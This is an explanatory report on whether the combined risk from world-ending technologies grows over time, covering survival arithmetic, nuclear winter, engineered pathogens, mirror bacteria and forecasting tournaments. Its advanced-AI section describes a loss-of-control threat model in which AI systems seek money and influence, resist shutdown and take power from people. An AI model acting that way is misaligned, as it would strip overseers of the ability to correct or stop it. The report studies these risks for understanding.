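# World-ending technologies and whether their combined risk grows with time

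## The argument and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For most of history, only natural events, such as a very large asteroid impact, could have caused one. Nuclear weapons added a human-made cause in the middle of the twentieth century, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be adding more. This report uses "world-ending technologies" to mean those whose use, misuse or failure could cause an existential catastrophe.

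The chance that any one of them does so in a given year may be small. According to one line of argument that is little comfort, because small risks add up across technologies and compound over the centuries. The argument has five premises:

1. Several technologies, existing or on the way, could each cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Inventions last. Once people know how to build something, the knowledge rarely disappears.
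3. New world-ending technologies keep arriving, and access to the old ones spreads: more people, groups and states become able to cause a catastrophe with them.
4. Defences do not keep pace.
5. The risks are independent enough to add up. (Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged.)

Therefore the combined yearly risk grows, and over a long enough time catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

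That conclusion contains two claims, that the risks add up and that they grow. The risks add up if several such technologies exist, remain in the world once invented, and pose roughly independent risks (premises 1, 2 and 5). For the total to grow, new dangers or new users must also keep coming, and defences must lag behind them (premises 3 and 4). If invention stopped tomorrow and nobody else ever gained access to a nuclear weapon or a dangerous pathogen, the existing risks would still add up to some yearly total, which would stay flat if nothing else changed. Catastrophe would still become nearly certain over a long enough period, because the chance of having avoided it shrinks with every year of risk. Growth would make catastrophe likely sooner, but the most alarming part of the conclusion, that catastrophe is nearly certain eventually, does not depend on it.

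### From von Neumann to Ord

John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine, contains most of these premises. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had helped build the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His argument starts from geography. The industrial revolution made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. Because human habits and reaction times stayed the same, the added speed mostly widened the area that large undertakings affected, and did little to shorten them. The world had room for this expansion from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, but by 1955 the effects spanned the whole earth and could spread no further.

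Nuclear weapons were only the extreme case. Von Neumann feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure, which is a military version of premise 4. He expected the situation to worsen as more nations acquired their own weapons, and thought that nuclear war might give way to possibilities "even more awful". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later recast this worry as drawing balls from an urn.

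Von Neumann argues that banning dangerous inventions would not help because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He says military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. A lasting ban would need worldwide enforcement, and any authority strong enough to enforce it would be a sign that nations had already settled the disputes that made the ban necessary.

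Some of the essay's forecasts were poor. Von Neumann expected deliberate control of the climate within a few decades and thought energy might become as free as air. His point about lions and lambs does not depend on those forecasts, but its practical importance depends on how much a delay is worth. Clancy (2024) remarks in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that a head start of several years for safer technologies, which von Neumann seems to have thought feasible, could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close. Von Neumann gave no probabilities and did not predict doom. He wrote that humanity had come through similar tests before, and that the only safety available was relative and depended on day-to-day judgment.

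In the same year, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, places it among the field's early landmarks. Later writers extended von Neumann's version of the argument, which addressed technological power in general rather than one weapon, as the manifesto did.

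The astronomer Carl Sagan did so in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in a passage that the philosopher Toby Ord uses as an epigraph in *The Precipice* (2020). Sagan imagines civilizations on many planets gaining world-altering powers from science almost at once. Some set limits on the use of these powers and pass through the "time of perils", while others perish. The phrase is now the standard name for a limited period of high existential risk followed by lasting low risk. Martin Rees, another astronomer, added to the list of dangers in 2003. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite Rees for the concern that science might cause disaster by accident or as a side effect, with no weapon involved.

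Ord's best guess is that humanity faced about a one in a hundred risk of existential catastrophe in the twentieth century and faces about a one in six risk in the twenty-first, and that the risk will rise in each later century if humanity's power continues to outgrow its wisdom. These figures are one philosopher's judgments, and he says they cannot be precise. He calls the present level of risk unsustainable. If it stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries.

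Yet Ord denies that extinction is inevitable, or even the most likely outcome. He thinks humanity will probably reduce the risk in time. Sagan describes lucky planets that do so, and von Neumann, though gloomy, left the matter open. All three accept that powerful inventions endanger their makers, but they stop short of the conclusion roughly at premise 4, because they think people might still correct the lag in defences, or in the wisdom to use them.

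### Two sizes of catastrophe

Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord describes two others: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that humanity can never escape. Philosophers disagree about where the boundary lies. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether to define the term by how events turn out or by the prospects lost at the time, and whether the loss that counts is one of potential or of expected value. The arithmetic below is the same under any of these definitions as long as the loss is permanent, though the numbers used in it may differ.

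A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, and the world recovered. Global catastrophes can happen repeatedly, and people can learn from each one, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once.

Talk of "ending civilization" tends to blur the two, which makes premise 1 much easier to believe. A nuclear war that killed billions of people, but left survivors who rebuilt over the next few centuries, would be a global catastrophe and among the worst events in history. But evidence that such a war could happen is not by itself evidence for premise 1.

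### State risk and transition risk

A state risk is one that lasts as long as some condition lasts. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk every year that they exist, and so do asteroids. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains that unless someone learns to deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the earth by 2030 than by 2029.

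A transition risk, or step risk, is one that humanity faces once, when it moves to a new level of technology. The usual example is AI. The first systems more capable than people might escape human control, but spending twenty years on the transition instead of ten would not in itself double the chance of that happening. The Forum's entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

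The argument uses a different premise for each kind of risk. State risks compound because inventions last, while transition risks accumulate because new inventions keep arriving. A permanent halt to invention would therefore stop new transition risks from arising but leave humanity exposed to its existing state risks indefinitely.

Some human-made risks are state risks. Nuclear arsenals are one example. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of the subject, gives another in a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, which would be dangerous for as long as people had it. Much of the argument's long-run force comes from cases like these. The Forum's entry associates natural risks with states and human-made risks with transitions, and is too quick to infer that most existential risk comes from transitions.

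### The hazard rate and the survival formula

Tracking risk over time requires a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The rate is conditional on survival because a civilization that has already perished faces no further risk. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, a civilization that reaches the start of any year has a 99.9% chance of surviving that year.

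Surviving two years means surviving the first and then the second, so the chances multiply: 0.999 × 0.999, and so on for as many years as one likes. For a hazard rate that may change from moment to moment, the same reasoning works with very short intervals in place of years. In each interval the survival probability shrinks by a fraction equal to the hazard rate times the length of the interval. Write *h*(*s*) for the hazard rate at time *s*, and *S*(*t*) for the probability that no existential catastrophe has happened by time *t*. Then

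$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right)$$

The integral is the cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The chance of surviving to time *t* is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the cumulative risk. Cumulative risk is not a probability and can exceed 1, but when it is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. A cumulative risk of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, 1 means a 63% chance, and 10 makes catastrophe almost certain.

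The table gives survival probabilities for two cases. In the first, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, a little over half the average yearly rate implied by Ord's estimate of one in six per century. This hazard could come from a single technology or, if premise 5 holds, be the sum of the hazards from three technologies at 0.02%, 0.03% and 0.05%. The cumulative risk is 0.1 after 100 years, 1 after 1,000 years and 10 after 10,000 years. In the second case, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 1% a year.

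| Years | Hazard constant at 0.1% a year | Hazard starting at 0.1% and growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 84% |
| 300 | 74% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | practically zero |

The middle column shows a risk that adds up but doesn't grow. Hardly anyone would notice this risk in a lifetime, yet after about 700 years it makes survival less likely than not, and after 10,000 years the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. In the right-hand column, the risk also grows, which makes little difference in the first century but an enormous one by the third. Someone living in the first century would find it hard to tell from experience whether the risk was growing.

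A transition risk is counted once for the whole transition, however many years it takes. A transition with a 5% chance of catastrophe multiplies the probability of survival by 0.95. Twenty such transitions, with independent risks, would leave a survival probability of about 36%, close to the probability after a thousand years with an annual risk of 0.1%.

Under the formula, catastrophe is inevitable only if cumulative risk increases without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that cumulative risk can stay limited only if, roughly speaking, the world eventually grows ever safer.

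### The natural baseline

Human-made hazards can be compared with the risk humanity has always faced from nature. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated a ceiling for this natural risk using only how long humans have already survived. They assumed a constant extinction rate *μ*, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is *e* to the power −*μt*, and asked which values of *μ* would make the observed survival implausibly unlikely.

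The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. A yearly extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 or higher would have given it at most a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural rate is probably lower. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* alone supports weaker limits. It puts the rate below 1 in 87,000 by the same one-in-ten standard, and below 1 in 14,000 if one rejects only rates that would have given the species a one-in-a-million chance or less of surviving.

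The tightest limit treats the whole genus as one unbroken run of survival, although several of its species died out. The fossil record suggests that this does not distort the result much. The median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the record. One estimate of the median extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, which is slightly above the tightest limit and well below the other two.

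The calculation also has a selection problem, because only a species that had survived could carry it out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways humans might have become capable of science. In the simplest, where the ability arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for this changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The problem becomes serious only if the ability almost never appears early, which they find implausible.

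At the natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have about a 99% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years. The constant hazard of 0.1% a year in the example above is 870 times as high, so the total risk over 1,000 years would be the same as the natural hazard would produce over 870,000 years.

The baseline covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins relay a caution from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, that it leaves out how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. It also puts no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, which earlier humans never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If one nuclear war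 in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the weakest of the three limits. However, the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was not an average year.

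## Which technologies could end the world, and how likely each is thought to be

Chemical, nuclear and biological weapons are all called "weapons of mass destruction", and many writers now group advanced AI with them, but they differ greatly in how much harm they could do. Premise 1 concerns only technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe. To identify these, it helps to ask whether the harm can reach everyone, whether it spreads by itself, who can use the technology, and what defence exists.

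| | Can the harm reach everyone? | Does it spread by itself? | Who can use it? | What defence exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | No, only people in the area attacked | No | States and a few well-funded groups | Masks, shelter, evacuation, treatment |
| Nuclear weapons | Not by blast; perhaps by famine | Smoke could spread worldwide | Nine states | Deterrence, food reserves; little can stop a large attack |
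| Engineered pathogens | Possibly | Yes, from person to person | States and skilled laboratories, with access widening | Detection, isolation, vaccines, clean air |
| Advanced AI | Possibly, through machines, weapons or institutions | Software copies itself cheaply | A few companies build the leading systems; very many people use them | Safety training, monitoring, shutdown, all imperfect |

### Chemical weapons

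A chemical agent does not reproduce. It can poison only as many people as the released quantity reaches, and it thins out as it drifts. To fill the air over an area *A* up to a height *h* with a lethal concentration *c*, an attacker needs a mass of at least

$$M = c \times h \times A$$

Doubling the area a chemical weapon covers takes at least twice as much agent, and wind and chemical breakdown increase the amount needed. Covering the earth's 149 million square kilometres of land would take at least 149 million times as much as covering one square kilometre. The attacker would also have to deliver it almost everywhere at once, because the first attacks would warn everybody else. During the First World War, industrial states made gas in bulk and fired it at massed troops for more than three years. By the usual estimate, it killed about 90,000 people, roughly 1% of the war's military dead.

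The best-known attack by a private group came from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with thousands of followers, ample money, trained scientists and a leader who preached a coming apocalypse. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on crowded Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed fourteen people, one of whom died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands sought treatment. The group had killed eight people in an earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto, and had also tried biological weapons without killing anyone.

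Aum Shinrikyo is evidence that some organised groups want mass death, which people sometimes doubt. Its attack also shows how limited the harm from a chemical weapon is. More competent attackers could have killed far more people on those trains, but the harm would still have ended near the trains and stations. Most analysts therefore treat chemical weapons as a means of mass murder and leave them off lists of existential risks.

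### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear blast, heat and local fallout are limited in much the same way as gas, because covering more area takes more weapons. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them American or Russian. That is enough to destroy every large city in the countries at war and kill hundreds of millions of people, but not enough to strike everywhere people live.

The argument that nuclear war could cause a worldwide catastrophe depends on nuclear winter. Burning cities would send up soot, and very hot fires might lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it would spread around the globe and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall, harvests would fail, and countries that had not been bombed would run out of food. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined climate, crop and fishery models and estimated that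 a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

Each step in that chain is disputed, and the first step matters most. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). In their simulation, most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel in the burning city, and nobody can settle the dispute by experiment.

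Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, had the same disagreement. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Some asked how well soot from volcanoes can stand in for soot from cities. Others suspected that campaigning for arms control had biased the research, though one team admitted that frightening results might instead have prompted the campaigning.

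In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, roughly a billion people would still be alive after the second year, which falls short of extinction. Participants in the tournament noted that most targets lie in the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or Arctic tundra that no one would have reason to bomb. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he knew of no scientific pathway from all-out war with the arsenals of that time to human extinction, and no solid account of how it could end civilization permanently. He added that stockpiles, which had fallen since 1986, would probably start to rise. Whether nuclear weapons belong in premise 1 depends on what happens to the survivors.

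### Pathogens, natural and engineered

A pathogen multiplies inside its victims, so the size of the first release doesn't limit the death toll. If every infected person infects two others and nothing interferes, 33 doublings turn one case into more than eight billion. In practice, something has always slowed the spread, as people recover and become immune, change their behaviour, or die before they can infect many others. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and European diseases, together with conquest, killed up to 90% of the people in parts of the Americas, but neither brought humanity close to extinction. One team in the tournament observed that many of the worst epidemics began when a known disease reached people with no immunity to it. Because the world is now so connected, a comparable toll would require a disease that is new to everyone.

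Someone might engineer a pathogen capable of wiping out humanity by combining traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as high lethality and easy spread before symptoms appear. Sceptics answer that these traits constrain one another, since a microbe that disables its host quickly gives the host less time to infect others. Its makers would also struggle to predict how it would behave without testing it on people. And killing most of humanity is much easier than killing all of it, because the species could survive in a single country or island group that closed its borders in time.

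Many participants in the tournament doubted that states would want such a weapon. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they thought nobody can aim a contagious disease and that bombs and bullets work more reliably. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a cheap deterrent, and that a group bent on killing everyone would not care about aim. The median expert on biological risk expected about ten countries to be suspected of running biological weapons programmes by 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) expected seven. A disease could also escape by accident, and Ord told an audience in 2024 that credible investigations split about evenly on whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

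Defences against disease have improved. Experts in early 2020 thought a Covid-19 vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Ord also places hope in sequencing all the genetic material in waste water or hospital samples, which could reveal an unknown pathogen early, and in filtering or disinfecting indoor air. Both would work against new diseases and be of little use to an attacker.

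Mirror bacteria, a proposed kind of organism, might get past most such defences. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Every known organism uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, and so do the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala and 37 co-authors warned that mirror bacteria might evade much of this recognition, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Some of them had earlier worked towards making such cells. They judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and urged scientists not to try to make them unless strong evidence of safety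 emerges.

Mirror life weakens the sceptics' case. A mirror bacterium that could live in soil and water would not need to keep its hosts alive to spread, and one that also attacked crops could starve people it never infected. However, nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and it is uncertain how well one would grow outside a laboratory, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it.

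### Advanced AI

The main existential worry about AI is loss of control, in which capable systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system has learned. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, computers and influence, and harder to achieve after being shut down, so a system that plans well has some reason to seek those resources and resist shutdown. If it were more capable than people, and people had already let it run important institutions, they might not be able to take power back. A lasting loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

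Forecasters in the tournament disagreed largely about whether AI could kill everyone. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, lists the objections that the logistics would be very hard, that people would defend themselves, and that a system would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places. Other forecasters replied that AI would have many means, including weapons that people had already invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. These objections to extinction have much less force against a permanent loss of control, which would not require finding people in remote places.

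Ord took some comfort in 2024 from the turn to language models. Earlier leading systems were trained to win games and learned nothing about human values, while language models were trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. The remaining difficulty was making a system care about ethics. He also noted that language models only predict text unless someone builds them into agents. Companies have since built such agents, which carry out long tasks unattended, so his second reason for comfort mostly no longer applies.

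In 2026 companies and governments began to treat some AI models as dangerous in themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how Anthropic, a leading developer, held back its Mythos model, which some forecasters took as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both steps weaken the case that dangerous abilities are far off, though neither shows that a system would use them against its makers.

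The institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, which would fall far short of ending civilization.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord divided his one-in-six estimate for the next hundred years among particular causes.

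| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's table has no row for chemical weapons. His "other human-made risks" include inescapable dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. Together with the unforeseen risks, they come to about 5%, nearly a third of his total.

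Ord intends the figures to convey the right order of magnitude and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, calls even that range surprisingly narrow. Asteroid estimates can draw on records and tested models, but the figures for most other causes could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The post points out that "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. It might cover only systems that seize power, or it might also include systems that obey a tyrant or a gradual handover that nobody chose. If Ord meant only the first, his total for AI should be higher than one in ten.

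Ord revisited the subject in 2024 but gave no new numbers, because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since the most extreme emissions and the most extreme climate sensitivity both now looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. Work on reducing nuclear risk had also become harder to fund because the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the field's funding, had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, he found large changes in both directions and no clear overall effect on the risk.

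### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's judgment, however careful, is weak evidence. The tournament was designed to improve on it by having people with different kinds of knowledge debate. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and explained their reasons. They then worked in teams, read one another's arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

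No one can score a forecast for 2100 in 2022, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best earned more. The hope is that people who think clearly about the question will also foresee what other careful people will conclude. Participants who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

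The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The medians below are for the period to 2100, and "experts" are specialists in each field. The last row, which covers any cause, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
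|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey, because the organisers did not want participants to write down ideas that might help an attacker. Only seven experts on biological risk completed the survey's final round. The main tournament included a question about a smaller disaster, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters put the probability at 4% and experts at 10.25%.

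The experts also chose to take part, and the organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about these dangers is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert column therefore gives the views of some worried specialists and should not be taken as the opinion of virologists or computer scientists in general.

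### Why the groups differ most on extinction

For engineered pathogens, the relative gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates widens with the size of the disaster. The experts' estimate is about two and a half times the superforecasters' for a death toll above 1%, almost four times for a toll above 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. For nuclear weapons, the experts' estimate is double the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about seven times theirs for extinction.

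For lesser disasters, both superforecasters and experts can start from the historical record. Most teams put the historical rate of natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. A rate of 0.3% a year implies about a 21% chance of one by 2100. Both groups lowered that estimate to account for modern medicine, superforecasters to 3.63% and experts to 8.14%. Extinction has no such record, so forecasters have to judge whether a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone who survived its first months. The tournament's threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors, or about one person in 1.6 million.

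Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. The estimate is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. For engineered pathogens, the result is about 1 in 80 for superforecasters and 1 in 3 for experts. For nuclear weapons, it is about 1 in 54 and 1 in 15, and the institute suspects that the groups disagree more about nuclear winter than about war.

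AI does not fit the pattern, because the implied chances are close, about 1 in 6 and 1 in 4, and most of the disagreement is over whether a catastrophe will happen at all. To find the source of this disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement.

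The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Their forecasts were much closer over a thousand years, when sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, which matters less to an argument about the long run.

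In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument moved neither side much. They think this makes sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that no result would prove them wrong for decades. The most worried forecasters gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits that account. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, as if part of each answer reflected a general outlook rather than the particular danger.

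### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 short-term questions out of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was not noticeably related to opinions about extinction, so the results give no reason to prefer either column of the table.

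Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

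In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Experts put it at 2%, or 6% on the same assumption. By the forecasters' own reasoning, anyone who finds that assumption more plausible now than it seemed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, has reason to move towards the higher figures.

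The institute's 2026 panel included this condition in its questions. If AI progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimate is 10%, and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. Even the 10% estimate for AI is slightly below the 12% that the 2022 experts gave without any condition. The two panels had different members, but expert estimates of the chance of a mass-death catastrophe have not risen sharply despite four years of unexpectedly fast AI progress.

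IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that in 2026 a panel of 272 experts convened at MIT judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. This finding has almost no bearing on premise 1, because the panel's definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which a single large cyberattack might cause.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

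Very small probabilities are hard to state, let alone to get right. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that forecasters have little incentive to be careful with them. Under a common scoring rule, which squares the error, a forecaster who says 0.1% for something that never happens loses one millionth of a point. One who says 0.01% loses a hundred-millionth, and the difference is too small to motivate hard work. Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested it on them.

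The answers also vary enormously around the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, converts each participant's total risk of extinction into a yearly rate. The lowest non-zero rate is about one in eight trillion, and 5% of the non-zero rates are below about one in eight million. Some answers also do not fit together. The median expert on biological risk expected no biological attack with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet gave a 3% chance of an engineered pathogen killing hundreds of millions by 2100. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular routes to disaster, or that experts may have been considering routes the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

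Forecasters also disagree about how the dangers rank. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while superforecasters think nuclear weapons are about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The difference in definitions cannot explain a reversal that large. Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all rank AI first among these technologies as a threat to humanity's survival or future, though superforecasters think nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

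The lower estimates still give premise 1 some support. Spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction is about 1 in 7,800 a year, more than a hundred times the tightest upper limit on the natural extinction rate, 1 in 870,000. Their separate figures for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens all exceed that limit, though the figure for pathogens does so only slightly. The experts' 6% is about 1 in 1,300 a year. If these rates lasted a thousand years, humanity's chance of survival would be 88% at the superforecasters' rate and about 45% at the experts'. But AI makes up a large part of both totals, and if its danger is mainly confined to a single transition, neither rate can simply be assumed to continue.

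## Adding risks together, and what independence assumes

Ord's estimate of one in six combines many risks. Adding the separate risks together is a fair approximation when they are small, but not when they are large, since three risks of 40% would add up to 120%. The usual method instead multiplies the chances of surviving each risk, which assumes that the risks are independent (premise 5).

### The combined risk and its limits

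Take two technologies with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂ of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Humanity gets through the century only if it escapes both, and its chances of escaping each are 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂. If the risks are independent, escaping one does not change the chance of escaping the other, so the two probabilities multiply. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of catastrophe. The same steps work for any number *n* of risks:

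$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

For two independent risks, the combined risk is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂. The last term is the probability that both technologies would have ended humanity, which a plain sum would count twice. The independence assumption affects only the size of this overlap.

The words "would have" matter because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. In the formula, each *p* is the chance that a technology would cause a catastrophe during the century if nothing else did so first. If *p* instead meant the chance that a technology is the actual cause, no two causes could coincide, and the total risk would be the sum of the figures.

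Even without independence, the total has limits. It can't be smaller than the largest single risk, because removing the other dangers would still leave that one. Nor can it exceed the sum, which leaves out the overlap altogether:

$$\max(p_1,\ldots,p_n) \;\le\; P \;\le\; p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_n$$

The total risk is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks, or 1 if the sum is above 1. It equals the largest risk when the less likely catastrophes would happen only in futures where the most likely one would happen too. It equals the sum when no two catastrophes would happen in the same future.

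Suppose four technologies carry risks of 2%, 3%, 4% and 10% per century. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.90, or 82.1%, so the combined risk is 17.9%. However the risks depend on each other, the total lies between 10% and 19%. Assuming independence could therefore overstate the total by at most 7.9 percentage points or understate it by at most 1.1.

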